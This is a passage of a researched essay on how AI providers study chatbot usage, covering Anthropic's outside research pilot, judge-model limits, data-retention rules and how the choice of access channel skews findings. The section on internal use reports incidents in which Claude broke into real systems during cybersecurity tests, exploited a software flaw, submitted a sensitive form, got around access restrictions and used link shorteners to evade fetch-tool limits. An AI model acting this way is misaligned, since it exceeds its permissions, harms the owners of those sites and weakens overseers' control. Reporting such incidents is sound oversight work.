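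After an outside privacy audit, Anthropic released the same clusters and counts the groups had received. Other researchers can now check the groups' percentages, but not the labels they are based on.

### Stanford on how people work with Claude

In the SALT Lab's paper *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations to learn what kinds of tasks people bring to Claude, who directs the work and where it goes wrong. Several of their main percentages exclude conversations to which the relevant question did not apply.

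| Finding | Published figure | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The task is consequential or high-stakes | 56% | 37% |
| Claude actively teaches the user | 67% | 47% |
| The user leads and Claude assists | 72% | 71% |
| Something slows the user's progress | 49.7% | 49.7% |

The 56% excludes the third of conversations that had no task with clear stakes. Consequential tasks appeared in 37% of all conversations, not in "over half of Claude conversations" as Anthropic wrote in its August summary of the pilot. The threshold for "consequential" is also fairly low, since the instructions to the judge give a carefully worded email to a client as an example. The high-stakes category, which includes regulatory filings and contracts with legal liability, covers about 8% of all conversations.

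People put more effort into important tasks. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for the most trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, while the share of users who took Claude's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. These shares may overstate how often people use the text as it is, because they can edit it after leaving the chat.

Shao and colleagues define friction broadly enough to include vague requests and rounds of clarification, so their 49.7% figure for friction is not a failure rate. They traced 38.6% of the friction to Claude, 19.4% to the user and 42.0% to both, typically when Claude misread a vague request. Users who challenged Claude's reasoning reached a productive outcome 81.5% of the time, more often than users who reworded the same request. This doesn't prove that challenging Claude works better, because users who can spot a flaw in its reasoning may already know more about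 the subject.

In a comparison of 19 countries, users in those whose governments ranked as better prepared for AI more often asked Claude to explain its output and less often accepted it as it was. Shao and colleagues suggest that AI could therefore widen gaps in skill between countries. The comparison needs caution because none of the three such relationships they tested would be statistically significant after the simplest standard correction for multiple tests. The countries may also differ in what people use Claude for.

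The researchers tested the labels only weakly. For each facet, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those from Claude Haiku 4.5. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers then rewrote the prompts until the labels matched 100% of the time. The rewriting improved the prompts, but the final score doesn't measure their accuracy because the researchers had adjusted them to fit those conversations. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 75%.

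### Early results from Oxford and METR

In early December 2026, Anthropic's page on the pilot still listed the Oxford and METR papers as unfinished, so only Anthropic's summaries of their early results were available.

The Oxford group is studying how people feel while using Claude and how Claude behaves during those conversations. Users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, pushed back more where it refused or disagreed, and were more intellectually engaged where it was eccentric. Absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to one another in much the same way as in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

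METR is using Claude Code sessions to estimate how much time coding agents save. It had already tried the idea on a smaller set of transcripts in February, when METR (2026) defined a time savings factor, following earlier work by Anthropic:

$$\text{time savings factor}=\frac{\text{estimated time without AI}}{\text{estimated time with AI}}$$

If a task that would have taken a programmer three hours without AI takes one hour with it, the factor is 3. Nobody observes the time without AI, so Claude estimates it from the session. In the pilot, METR compared such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation.

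Claude's time estimates can correlate perfectly with the true times and still overstate the savings. If three tasks really take one, two and four hours and Claude estimates two, four and eight, every time savings factor is twice what it should be. A constant error like this would cancel out when METR compares an older Claude model with a newer one. METR's early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time. But the comparison would still be wrong if people gave the newer model different tasks and Claude overestimated the time for those by a larger factor.

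An experiment that assigns some tasks to be done without AI would avoid this guesswork, but such experiments have become harder to run. A week after its work on transcripts, METR (2026) reported that many developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR believes their absence made the measured speed-up too low. Cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also changed who took part.

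### Does a warm assistant improve the user's mood?

The Oxford results could mean that Claude's warmth makes people feel better. They could also mean that cheerful people bring out a warmer response, or that the subject of the conversation influences both. An invented example with 200 conversations shows how the last explanation could produce the same pattern:

| Subject | Claude's manner | Conversations | Users in a good mood |
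|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a party | Warm | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Planning a party | Not warm | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Fixing a broken program | Warm | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Fixing a broken program | Not warm | 80 | 16 (20%) |

Within each topic, users are equally likely to be in a good mood whether or not Claude is warm. But with the topics combined, 68% of users are in a good mood when Claude is warm and only 32% when it isn't. Researchers can correct for topic if they record it, but not for differences they can't see, such as the kind of day the user has had.

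The judge could also create a link because it reads both sides of a conversation. A friendly reply from Claude might lead it to rate an ambiguous user message as happier.

Assigning the assistant's manner at random removes the first two problems. The trial by Phang and colleagues did this with an engaging voice and a neutral one. The engaging voice showed more signs of emotion, as its designers intended, but users did not show a matching increase. This doesn't contradict Oxford's finding, because the trial measured emotional language in voice chats, while Oxford studied mood in text. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people simply take on the assistant's tone.

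### When Claude judges Claude

In the disempowerment study, Claude Opus 4.5 judged conversations that mostly involved Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models from the same company have similar training and may make the same errors. If both treat a flattering answer as reasonable, the judge will record no problem, and a larger sample will not correct the error. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to see its own behaviour as helpful, but point out that it may also better understand the principles behind its answers.

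A judge may also miss feelings that people don't put into words. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) describes a test in which four members of a research lab talked to a robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both the person and the model rated the conversation after each turn. One participant's rating of how strange the conversation felt rose from 2 to 5 during a discussion of souls and consciousness, while Claude's rating stayed at 2. When another participant told the robot "I don't want to talk to you", Claude lowered its estimate of that person's enjoyment from 4 to 2. Four people are too few to establish an error rate, but the contrast suggests that a count of distressed users will mostly include those who say they are distressed.

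Comparing the judge model's labels with human ones can reveal shared blind spots, provided that people label the conversations before seeing the model's answers. A provider could also run another company's open-weight model as a second judge of the same sample on the provider's own servers, so no conversations would leave the provider. Disagreement between the two judges would not show which was right, but it would show readers how much a result depended on the choice of judge.

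### The case for independent access

A provider that studies its own chatbot chooses which questions to ask and which results to publish. In 2024, Gabriel Nicholas called for researchers to have access to usage data so that AI policy could be based on evidence of what people do. That year, Merlin Stein and colleagues argued that governments should collect information linking the use of AI systems to their effects.

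The pilot supports the case for access in two ways. Anthropic says the groups pursued research that its own staff would not have thought of. METR's project also overlaps with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. If an outside group reaches different conclusions from similar data, readers will have a reason to question the company's account.

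Still, the groups were not fully independent. Anthropic controlled the tool and the data, selected the groups, and paid for the Clio runs. A critic it did not trust would have had no right to take part. The published clusters partly make up for this, but they cover only the questions that the three groups asked.

Anthropic describes the pilot as slow and resource-intensive. Staff had to help design each study, run the trial on WildChat, review the questions for legal and privacy problems, and read every cluster. Stanford's paper appeared about nine months after the partnerships began, and by then its data was six months old.

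A standard set of tested questions would spare reviewers from starting from scratch each time, but it would take away some of the freedom that made the pilot worthwhile. Anthropic has invited other researchers to register their interest but has not decided how many studies it can support.

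## Which access channels enter the data

The outside groups in Anthropic's pilot could choose their own questions, but not whose conversations were used to answer them. Every conversation came from someone on a Free, Pro or Max plan. Most usage studies have a similar limit, which readers can easily miss when a title is as broad as *How People Use ChatGPT*.

The table below lists what the main analyses sampled. One of them, the Anthropic Economic Index, is a series of reports on the kinds of work people do with Claude. The series added traffic from Anthropic's own API in September 2025.

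| Analysis | Source | What it sampled | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio's published results, 2024 | Tamkin and colleagues | Claude.ai Free and Pro | Team and Enterprise plans, all API traffic |
| Clio's safety runs | Tamkin and colleagues | Claude.ai and part of the first-party API | Some accounts, including trusted organizations with zero data retention |
| Economic Index, from September 2025 | Anthropic | Claude.ai and the first-party API | Cloud resale |
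| Stanford and Oxford studies, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude.ai Free, Pro and Max | Team, Enterprise and API |
| METR study, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Code on the same plans, only users who let Anthropic train on their data | Team, Enterprise and API |
| ChatGPT study, 2025 | Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Business and education plans, API, minors, people not logged in |
| Signals individual data, 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT consumer plans | Enterprise accounts and Codex |
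| *Work at the Frontier*, 2026 | Chin and Richmond | Individual accounts of people who had also joined ChatGPT Business | Their conversations on the business plan |
| TnT-LLM, 2024 | Wan and colleagues | Bing Copilot, a search chatbot | Microsoft's workplace chatbot |
| *AI in the Enterprise*, 2026 | Microsoft | M365 Copilot Chat, a workplace chatbot | Microsoft's consumer chatbots |
| Gemini image study, 2026 | Tucker-Ray and colleagues | Gemini conversations that made or edited images | All other Gemini use |

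None of these analyses covers Claude bought through a cloud reseller or models that people download and run themselves. Chat on business plans is also nearly absent. Microsoft's *AI in the Enterprise* is the only one based on observed use of a workplace product.

Suppose a paralegal asks Claude to summarize a lease. The conversation could appear in Clio's published research if she uses her own Pro plan, but not if she uses her firm's Enterprise plan. If she uses legal software that calls Anthropic's API, the Economic Index might include the request, but Anthropic's studies don't cover it if the software accesses Claude through Amazon Bedrock. If she instead runs an open-weight model on her laptop, no provider has a record of the request.

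Consumer samples also have gaps. METR's sample contains only programmers who agreed to let Anthropic train on their sessions, and people working on an employer's confidential code may well have refused. Users delete some conversations, so a study that samples months later will miss the chats that people least wanted to keep. The pilot's samples date from April and May 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5, so they don't cover how people use the company's most capable models.

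### Contracts and the processor's role

Tamkin and colleagues say they left out business customers because they wanted to study how individuals use Claude. Data protection law and contracts are other reasons to exclude them.

Under European law, a controller decides what to do with personal data and why, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a shopper types a question into an online shop's help window, the shop is normally the controller and the company running the model is its processor. *API and data retention* assigns Anthropic the processor role for its API. The shopper has no agreement with Anthropic and may not know that Claude is answering. Anthropic therefore needs the shop's permission, usually through the contract, before it uses the exchange for its own research. On a consumer plan, the user deals with Anthropic directly, and Anthropic's privacy policy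 already lets it analyse anonymized conversations in aggregate.

Anthropic can still use data for research when it is a processor. The Economic Index uses API traffic, and Anthropic may anonymize an organization's data for research where the contract allows it. Anthropic promises on its Clio help page that research runs never examine a specific customer's behaviour, which seems to allow business data in the totals.

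Whether a channel's data can be used also depends on what the provider wants it for, so the same transcript can be available for safety investigations but not for research. Tamkin and colleagues describe safety runs on API traffic as consistent with Anthropic's contracts, but they publish no results from that traffic.

Clio's aggregation threshold would also work less well on business data, because it counts accounts as well as conversations. If sixty employees of one law firm ask about the same unannounced merger from their own accounts, a cluster about the merger could pass a minimum of fifty accounts and still describe a single company. API traffic has the opposite problem. An online shop may serve 40,000 shoppers through one account, so a minimum number of accounts would hide all of them. A provider would need to count organizations for business plans and end users for the API, though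 it may not be able to tell those end users apart.

### What zero data retention leaves behind

Zero data retention leaves no records to analyze. Customers have to request it, and Anthropic enables it separately for each organization, even when several belong to the same account.

Zero data retention does not cover the Team and Enterprise chat apps, though some Enterprise customers can get a separate version for Claude Code. Several API features need to store data to work. Batch processing, which runs large jobs in the background, keeps data for 29 days, and the tool that lets Claude execute code can keep it for up to 30 days. Customers with zero data retention may still use these features, but the arrangement does not cover that data. Anthropic may also keep sessions for up to two years if its safety systems flag them.

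Anthropic may hold some records even from a customer with zero data retention, but they would make a poor sample because they would consist mostly of batch jobs and activity that had triggered an alarm. It is better to leave these customers out, as Tamkin and colleagues did, although some industries then go largely unobserved. Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required retention. Banks and hospitals are therefore probably among the users that published studies cover least.

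Anthropic's documentation is less clear about ordinary API customers. It states that conversation content "is not retained by default", except for the most capable models, but it also describes 30-day retention as the standard setting. If the API keeps nothing by default, anyone studying it would have to process requests as they arrive or arrange to store them. OpenAI more clearly limits retention of API logs to 30 days.

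### The 30-day rule for Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention as a general option for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six affected models. Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are available only to approved partners, while Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are generally available. Each Fable model is the matching Mythos model with extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

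The rule changed nothing for most customers, because Anthropic already kept conversations from consumer plans and from the Enterprise chat app. It affects only organizations that had zero data retention, whether they bought Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An organization that buys from Anthropic can turn on retention for a single workspace, a separate area with its own settings, and leave the rest of its traffic unstored. If it doesn't turn on retention, its requests to a covered model fail with an error.

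By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. According to Anthropic, a small set of approved reviewers can open material flagged by automated systems, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless they have been flagged or the law requires it to keep them.

It is less clear whether Anthropic may use these records for aggregate research. The retention page gives safety work as the purpose and does not mention research. Anthropic's wording in June was stricter. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, started by lebovic, quoted the company as promising not to use the data "for any non-safety-related purpose", which would exclude a Clio study of how businesses use Fable. That promise is missing from both the page Anthropic had online in July and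 the current one, and *Covered Models* refers readers to the company's general privacy pages for information on how it uses data.

I think the rule makes more conversations available for safety checks but not for published research. It did not change the terms for consumer plans, so researchers can study Fable conversations on those plans as before.

Customers objected to the rule. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that it led companies including Microsoft to restrict their internal use of the models. Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began designing with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. The system lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic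 for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber weapons, and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide how to respond.

Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal business applications. Willing's headline is therefore overstated. In November Anthropic still listed 30 days as the default for every covered model, and it offered the temporary exemption for Fable but not Mythos.

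The new system is worse than the June rule for studying how businesses use these models, at least in principle. The records will be kept long enough to study, but in storage that Anthropic does not control. OpenAI's equivalent, which Willing calls Private Safety Processing, would also leave the company with no stored conversations to study.

### What the cloud companies hold

Buying Claude through a cloud company can mean two quite different things. Sometimes Anthropic still handles the data, and sometimes the cloud company does.

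| Where the customer gets Claude | Data processor | Retained data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | Held by Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Held by Anthropic under the same controls |
| Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Anthropic | Same policy as the Claude API |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Customer sets retention for each Azure subscription |
| Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Stays in Google Cloud |
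| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Stays in AWS |

In a usage study, the phrase "first-party API" could include or exclude Claude Platform on AWS. The platform follows the same retention policy as the direct API, and Anthropic could technically sample both in the same way. Readers need to know whether it did, because companies that buy through AWS may differ from those that buy directly.

Amazon's terms for Bedrock changed during 2026. An early version of AWS's *Data retention*, the page that explains Bedrock's settings, required customers to choose the "provider_data_share" mode before they could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. That mode allows AWS to share content with the model's developer, which appears to conflict with Anthropic's assurance that retained data stays in AWS.

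A later version, written after Fable 5.1 came out, accepts a narrower mode for the Fable models called "aws_review", which authorizes AWS itself to review the content. AWS advises customers who use the old setting to switch where they can, because the new one "states the behavior that actually applies". This suggests that Anthropic sees little or nothing of what people type into Fable on Bedrock, even where a customer's settings would allow AWS to share it.

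Amazon and Google could study Claude use on the services they manage, if their contracts with customers allowed it. Such a study would cover users Anthropic can't see. The companies would also need a reason to publish, and they have at least as much commercial incentive as Anthropic to avoid revealing customers to competitors.

Conversation records from a downloaded model exist only on the computer that runs it or with whoever operates the server. A company can run an open version of Clio on its own logs, but nobody can draw a random sample across thousands of private machines. A developer can count downloads, but a copy that someone tried once would count the same as one that answers a million questions a day.

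### What business customers can see for themselves

Business customers now have tools that can show their own use in far more detail than a provider's published research does. Anthropic's Compliance API lets organizations retrieve records of their staff's activity. Its activity feed keeps data for six years. The API also captures transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines, in apps such as Claude Code, and keeps them for six years unless the organization has set its own limit. It does not capture sessions that have zero data retention in effect.

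Claude Code can separately log productivity data such as usage statistics, and Anthropic may retain this data even for a customer with zero data retention. A test feature also lets API customers export technical records of their requests to a monitoring service of their choice.

A business can use these records to see which teams have adopted Claude and what they do with it. Unlike a Clio researcher, it may also be able to read an individual employee's transcript. The paralegal's boss may therefore see much of what she does on the firm's Enterprise plan, while outside researchers see almost none of it. If she knows this, she may ask some questions from her own account instead, and then neither the firm's analytics nor a consumer study would show all the work she does with AI.

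These analytics don't fill the gap in the published record, because each customer sees only its own traffic. A bank could report how its staff use Claude, but it would choose what to include, and the banks willing to report might not be typical.

### Internal use and test runs

User studies also miss a provider's use of its own models. Staff use the models in their work, automated tests run them on simulated tasks, and training generates enormous numbers of transcripts. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, nearly 2,000 times as many as in one of the pilot's samples. They came from its security testers, other evaluations and training environments, and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that an AI agent assigns to part of a task.

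Anthropic was looking for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. An initial scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

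The first scan had failed because its search left out relevant transcripts, so the reviewers never saw them. For the wider search, Anthropic used a simple first pass to look for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added examples from everyday internal use. It describes four kinds of behaviour:

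- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have done so
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to escape limits on the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says those found so far had minimal real-world effect. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company had since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

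No sample of Claude.ai conversations, however large, could have contained any of these events. But internal records cannot replace such a sample. In the cybersecurity tests, for example, Claude ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models, and few members of the public would set it the same tasks. The two kinds of record are useful for different questions, and outsiders know about internal records mainly through what the provider decides to report.

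## How the choice of channel changes the findings

The Anthropic Economic Index is the best available evidence on how much the access channel matters, because it uses similar measures for conversations on Claude.ai and requests to Anthropic's own API. The two channels are fairly similar in what people use Claude for but differ greatly in how people work with it, so a consumer sample can't fully stand in for the API.

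### Claude.ai and the API compared

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) sampled one million Claude.ai conversations and one million API records from August 2025. It matched each to a task in O\*NET and looked at how the user and Claude divided the work. In "automation", the user hands over a task and either has little back-and-forth with Claude or gives feedback only as needed. In "augmentation", the user learns something, asks for comments on their own work, or develops it with Claude over several rounds.

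In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) repeated the comparison in *Economic primitives*, using data from November 2025 and some new questions.

| Measure | Data from | Claude.ai | First-party API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding | August | 36% | 44% |
| Teaching and library tasks, including coursework | August | 12% | 4% |
| Office and administrative tasks | August | 8% | 10% |
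| Automation | August | About 50% | 77% |
| Related to work | November | 46% | 74% |
| Task handed over with minimal back-and-forth | November | 32% | 64% |
| Successful, in Claude's judgment | November | 67% | 49% |
| Claude's estimate of the time a person would need without AI | November | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |

Estimating API use from the Claude.ai figures alone would get coding roughly right, but would overestimate education by a factor of three and greatly underestimate automation.

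Differences of a few percentage points should be treated with caution because they can come from the method. When Appel and colleagues used an older Claude model to reclassify the August conversations, the automation share on Claude.ai was 45% instead of 49%. The January report puts coding at 46% of API use in one chapter and 52% in another, and office tasks at 13% and 15%. Both shares are higher in the second chapter, possibly because it leaves out records that matched no task.

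### Why an API record is not a conversation

Clio can analyse a whole Claude.ai conversation. API requests arrive with nothing to link them to earlier exchanges, so Anthropic analyses each prompt and reply as a separate pair. Some of these pairs come from the middle of a longer session.

Suppose someone asks Claude for a letter to a landlord, then for a shorter version, then for a firmer ending. On Claude.ai this is one conversation, and a classifier would probably call it augmentation because the user and Claude refined the text together. Through an app built on the API, the same exchange produces three records. Each looks like a single instruction that Claude carried out, so the classifier could count all three as automation.

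Part of the 27-point gap in automation may therefore come from the form of the records. Anthropic could measure this by classifying one randomly chosen exchange from each Claude.ai conversation instead of the whole conversation. If automation on Claude.ai then rose from 50% to 60%, ten of the 27 points would be due to the form of the records rather than to how people use the two channels.

The success rates are also hard to compare across channels. Anthropic suggests that people on Claude.ai may succeed more often because they can clarify and correct as they go. But a judge that sees only one step of a longer job may also rate the work as unfinished, and one step takes less time than the whole job.

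One API account may serve thousands of people, so a few large customers can also shift the overall percentages. If a coding product that sent 10% of all API requests switched to another provider's model, coding's share of the remaining requests would fall from 44% to about 38%, even if no other customer changed its usage.

Software can also split one task into many requests. Claude Code breaks coding work into smaller API calls, which the Economic Index labels as separate tasks. One request for a bug fix may generate dozens of records, some of which look like file searches or test runs.

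### Coding's move toward the API

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a March study of February data, reported that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API. Since August 2025, the share of computer and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% in relative terms on the API and fallen by 18% on Claude.ai. Applied to the August figures, these changes give shares of about 50% for the API and 30% for Claude.ai. The same report puts the Claude.ai share at 35%, which does not match the calculated 30% unless Anthropic again used two different bases.

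Shares can change like this even if nobody moves to another channel. If 36 of 100 conversations on Claude.ai are about coding, and other uses grow from 64 to 84 while coding stays at 36, coding's share falls to 30%. Something like this happened between November and February, when personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations. Anthropic reported that new sign-ups were bringing in more casual users.

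Suppose 44 of every 100 API requests are for coding. If coding agents begin to split the same work into 27% more requests, those 44 become about 56, equal to the number of other requests. Coding's share then rises from 44% to 50%, even though the amount of coding work has not changed.

It is still likely that some programmers moved some of their work from Claude.ai to Claude Code, since Anthropic says Claude Code had grown into a large part of the API sample. Following the same accounts over time would show how many did. The growth of Claude Code also makes the API figures weaker evidence about companies, because individual programmers use it too.

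The March report also found that automation on the API fell sharply between November and February, so the Index's best-known number, 77% automation in August 2025, is out of date. Anthropic still described API workflows as far more likely than chats to involve handing over whole tasks.

### The same task in different products

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic sampled conversations every day instead of for one week. In its chat products and Cowork, an agent for office work, personal use was around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Personal use also rose at weekends in Claude Code and the API, but its share was lower there.

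An effect of when the samples were taken can therefore look like a difference between channels. Comparing a weekend chat study with a weekday API study, for example, would exaggerate the gap in personal use. The season matters too, since coursework on Claude.ai fell from 19% to 12% between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

The June report also compares how much people leave to Claude in different products. A classifier rated Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About a third of this difference arose because people make different things in Claude Code, and the rest because they delegated more of the same tasks. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

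Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher even among sessions that used the mid-range Sonnet models, so the gap isn't fully explained by Claude Code sessions using Anthropic's more capable Opus models far more often. Claude Code may encourage people to delegate, or people who already plan to delegate may choose it. The comparison can't separate these explanations because users weren't randomly assigned to a product.

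### Linking use to people

Usage records show what people ask for but seldom who they are. To connect the two, Anthropic surveyed a random sample of Claude users and linked each person's answers to up to 20 of their sessions on Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code from mid-May to early June. The survey could not reach people who use Claude through an API customer's app.

About 9,700 respondents remained after Anthropic removed anyone with fewer than five sessions, so the results provide little information about people who try Claude once or twice. Anthropic states that the respondents do not represent the general population. Only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

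The shortage of women in the sample also affects the usage figures. Among respondents in similar occupations, the share of automated sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men. If half the sample had been women and this difference had stayed the same, the average share of automated sessions would have been about 2.8 points lower.

The survey also shows that the tasks people use Claude for can differ widely from their jobs. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions. Anthropic attributes this to managers using Claude for other work, such as analysis or writing. Counting management tasks would therefore badly underestimate how many managers use Claude.

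### How scientists use chat and Claude Code

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (November 2026) shows how findings differ by product within one profession. It used a classifier to identify 207,049 research sessions on consumer plans from August and September, with 128,914 from chat and Cowork and 78,135 from Claude Code. The study compared these sessions with an estimate of how scientists divide their research time.

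| Activity | Chat and Cowork | Claude Code | Estimated share of research time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 33.7% | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Writing and communication | 32.0% | 17.6% | 16.0% |
| Data gathering | 11.5% | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 4.2% | 2.1% | 7.1% |

In chat, scientists use Claude almost equally for data analysis and writing, but in Claude Code, data analysis is nearly three times as common as writing. Someone who studied only one channel would therefore misjudge how scientists divide their use of Claude between the two tasks.

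Pooling all the sessions gives 39.1% for data analysis, but this figure depends on how many sessions each product contributed. Weighting the products equally would give 40.9%. Ideas accounted for a different share, 8%, in a separate sample from a third product, Claude Science, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Claude Science is a tool for researchers that had been in beta since June.

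The mix of fields differs even more between channels. Computer scientists are about 4.3% of the world's researchers, but their field accounted for 11.9% of chat sessions and 32.7% of Claude Code sessions. Coding by other scientists doesn't fully explain this, because the study assigned fields by research topic rather than by tool, according to a Korean summary by 9bow, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). A biologist's program for analysing proteins should therefore count as biology.

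The labels are fairly rough. On 5,000 synthetic transcripts, the classifier chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time. Task accuracy fell to 64% when the researchers left out transcripts that contained the wording of the correct label. Broad activities such as writing should be easier to identify than single tasks. But if the classifier makes different mistakes on chats and coding sessions, labelling errors could explain some of the gap between the products.

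Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) presents the results as showing where "scientists use Claude most". The sample supports a narrower claim because it leaves out scientists whose universities bought a business plan, as well as programs that call Claude automatically, which a laboratory might use to process thousands of images.

OpenAI published a similar study a day later. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. The two studies use different categories, cover different groups of scientists and average in different ways, so they don't show that scientists use ChatGPT to read and write but Claude to analyse data.

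Anthropic pooled all sessions, so frequent users count for more, whereas an average over scientists weights everyone equally. Suppose one scientist sends 900 messages, 10% of them about writing, and another sends 100, 90% of them about writing. Writing makes up 18% of the pooled messages, but the average of the two scientists' percentages is 50%.

### Accounts, people, conversations, requests and tokens

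The choice of what to count has an even larger effect across channels. In an invented week, a provider has these customers:

- 900 people chat from their own accounts. Each has five conversations of four requests, at 1,000 tokens per request.
- One shop runs a help window that 4,000 shoppers use. Each has one conversation of three requests, at 500 tokens per request.
- 100 programmers use a coding agent. Each runs 15 sessions of 60 requests, at 10,000 tokens per request.

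| What the analyst counts | Private chats | Shop's help window | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 90% | 0.1% | 10% |
| People | 18% | 80% | 2% |
| Conversations or sessions | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Requests | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| Tokens | 2% | 0.6% | 97% |

The main use of this model is private chat, customer service or programming, depending on the row, and all five rows are correct. Counting people suits questions about how many people the model might harm or help, and counting tokens suits questions about computing costs. Counting conversations comes closest to counting the occasions on which someone wanted something.

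Token counts also favour long tasks because an app that continues a conversation through the API normally sends the earlier text again with each request, so the same sentence can be counted many times. Token use varies widely between tasks even within chat and Cowork. In Anthropic's June data on work conversations, building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median, so one app counts as much as 15 or more explanations.

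Counts of people are often unavailable, and counts of conversations can mislead readers who treat them as counts of people, because a few operators with many accounts can generate as much activity as many ordinary users. Appel and colleagues ranked Utah second in the United States for Claude use per head; its share of use was 3.78 times its share of the working-age population. They found that a notable fraction of Utah's activity might come from coordinated abuse, though their checks suggested that this did not drive the results.

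Sometimes it matters little whether a study counts conversations or users. Anthropic's earlier work found no substantial difference between sampling Claude.ai conversations at random and balancing the sample by user. The 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied came from about 235,000 people, an average of only 1.7 sampled sessions each. The large distortions arise when a single total combines channels that people use very differently.

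### An overall rate from partial coverage

To get a rate for all use of a model, an analyst has to add up the channels in proportion to their size:

$$r=\sum_c w_c\,r_c$$

Here $r$ is the overall rate, $r_c$ is the rate in channel $c$, and $w_c$ is that channel's share of all traffic. The shares add up to 1 and must be counted in the same unit as the rates. In the invented week, private chats would have a weight of 45% for a rate per conversation but only 2% for a rate per token.

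Anthropic drew one million records from each channel, so the sample sizes do not show how large the channels are. A weighted average must fall within the range of the rates that go into it, so whatever the weights, coding made up between 36% and 44% of the combined August samples, and automation between about 50% and 77%.

When a study covers only some of the traffic, the formula has one observed part and one unknown part:

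$$r=w\,r_{\text{seen}}+(1-w)\,r_{\text{unseen}}$$

Suppose a provider can analyse 30% of its traffic and finds that 0.2% of that portion is misuse. This misuse makes up 0.06% of all traffic (0.3 × 0.2%). The misuse rate in the other 70% could be anything from zero to 100%, so without further assumptions, the overall rate lies between 0.06% and 70.06%.

The upper limit is implausibly high, but only an assumption about the unseen traffic can lower it. If misuse is at most five times as common there as in the observed traffic, the unseen rate is at most 1%, and the overall rate is at most 0.06% + 0.7%, or 0.76%.

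| Misuse in unseen traffic, compared with observed traffic | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06% |
| Equally common | 0.20% |
| Five times as common | 0.76% |
| Twenty times as common | 2.86% |
| All unseen traffic is misuse | 70.06% |

Publishing 0.2% as the rate for the whole model means choosing the second row. Wider coverage makes this choice matter less. If the provider could analyse 60% of its traffic and found the same 0.2%, the limit under the five-times assumption would fall from 0.76% to 0.52%. Both limits also depend on the observed 0.2% being exact, and a classifier's false alarms could make it far too high.

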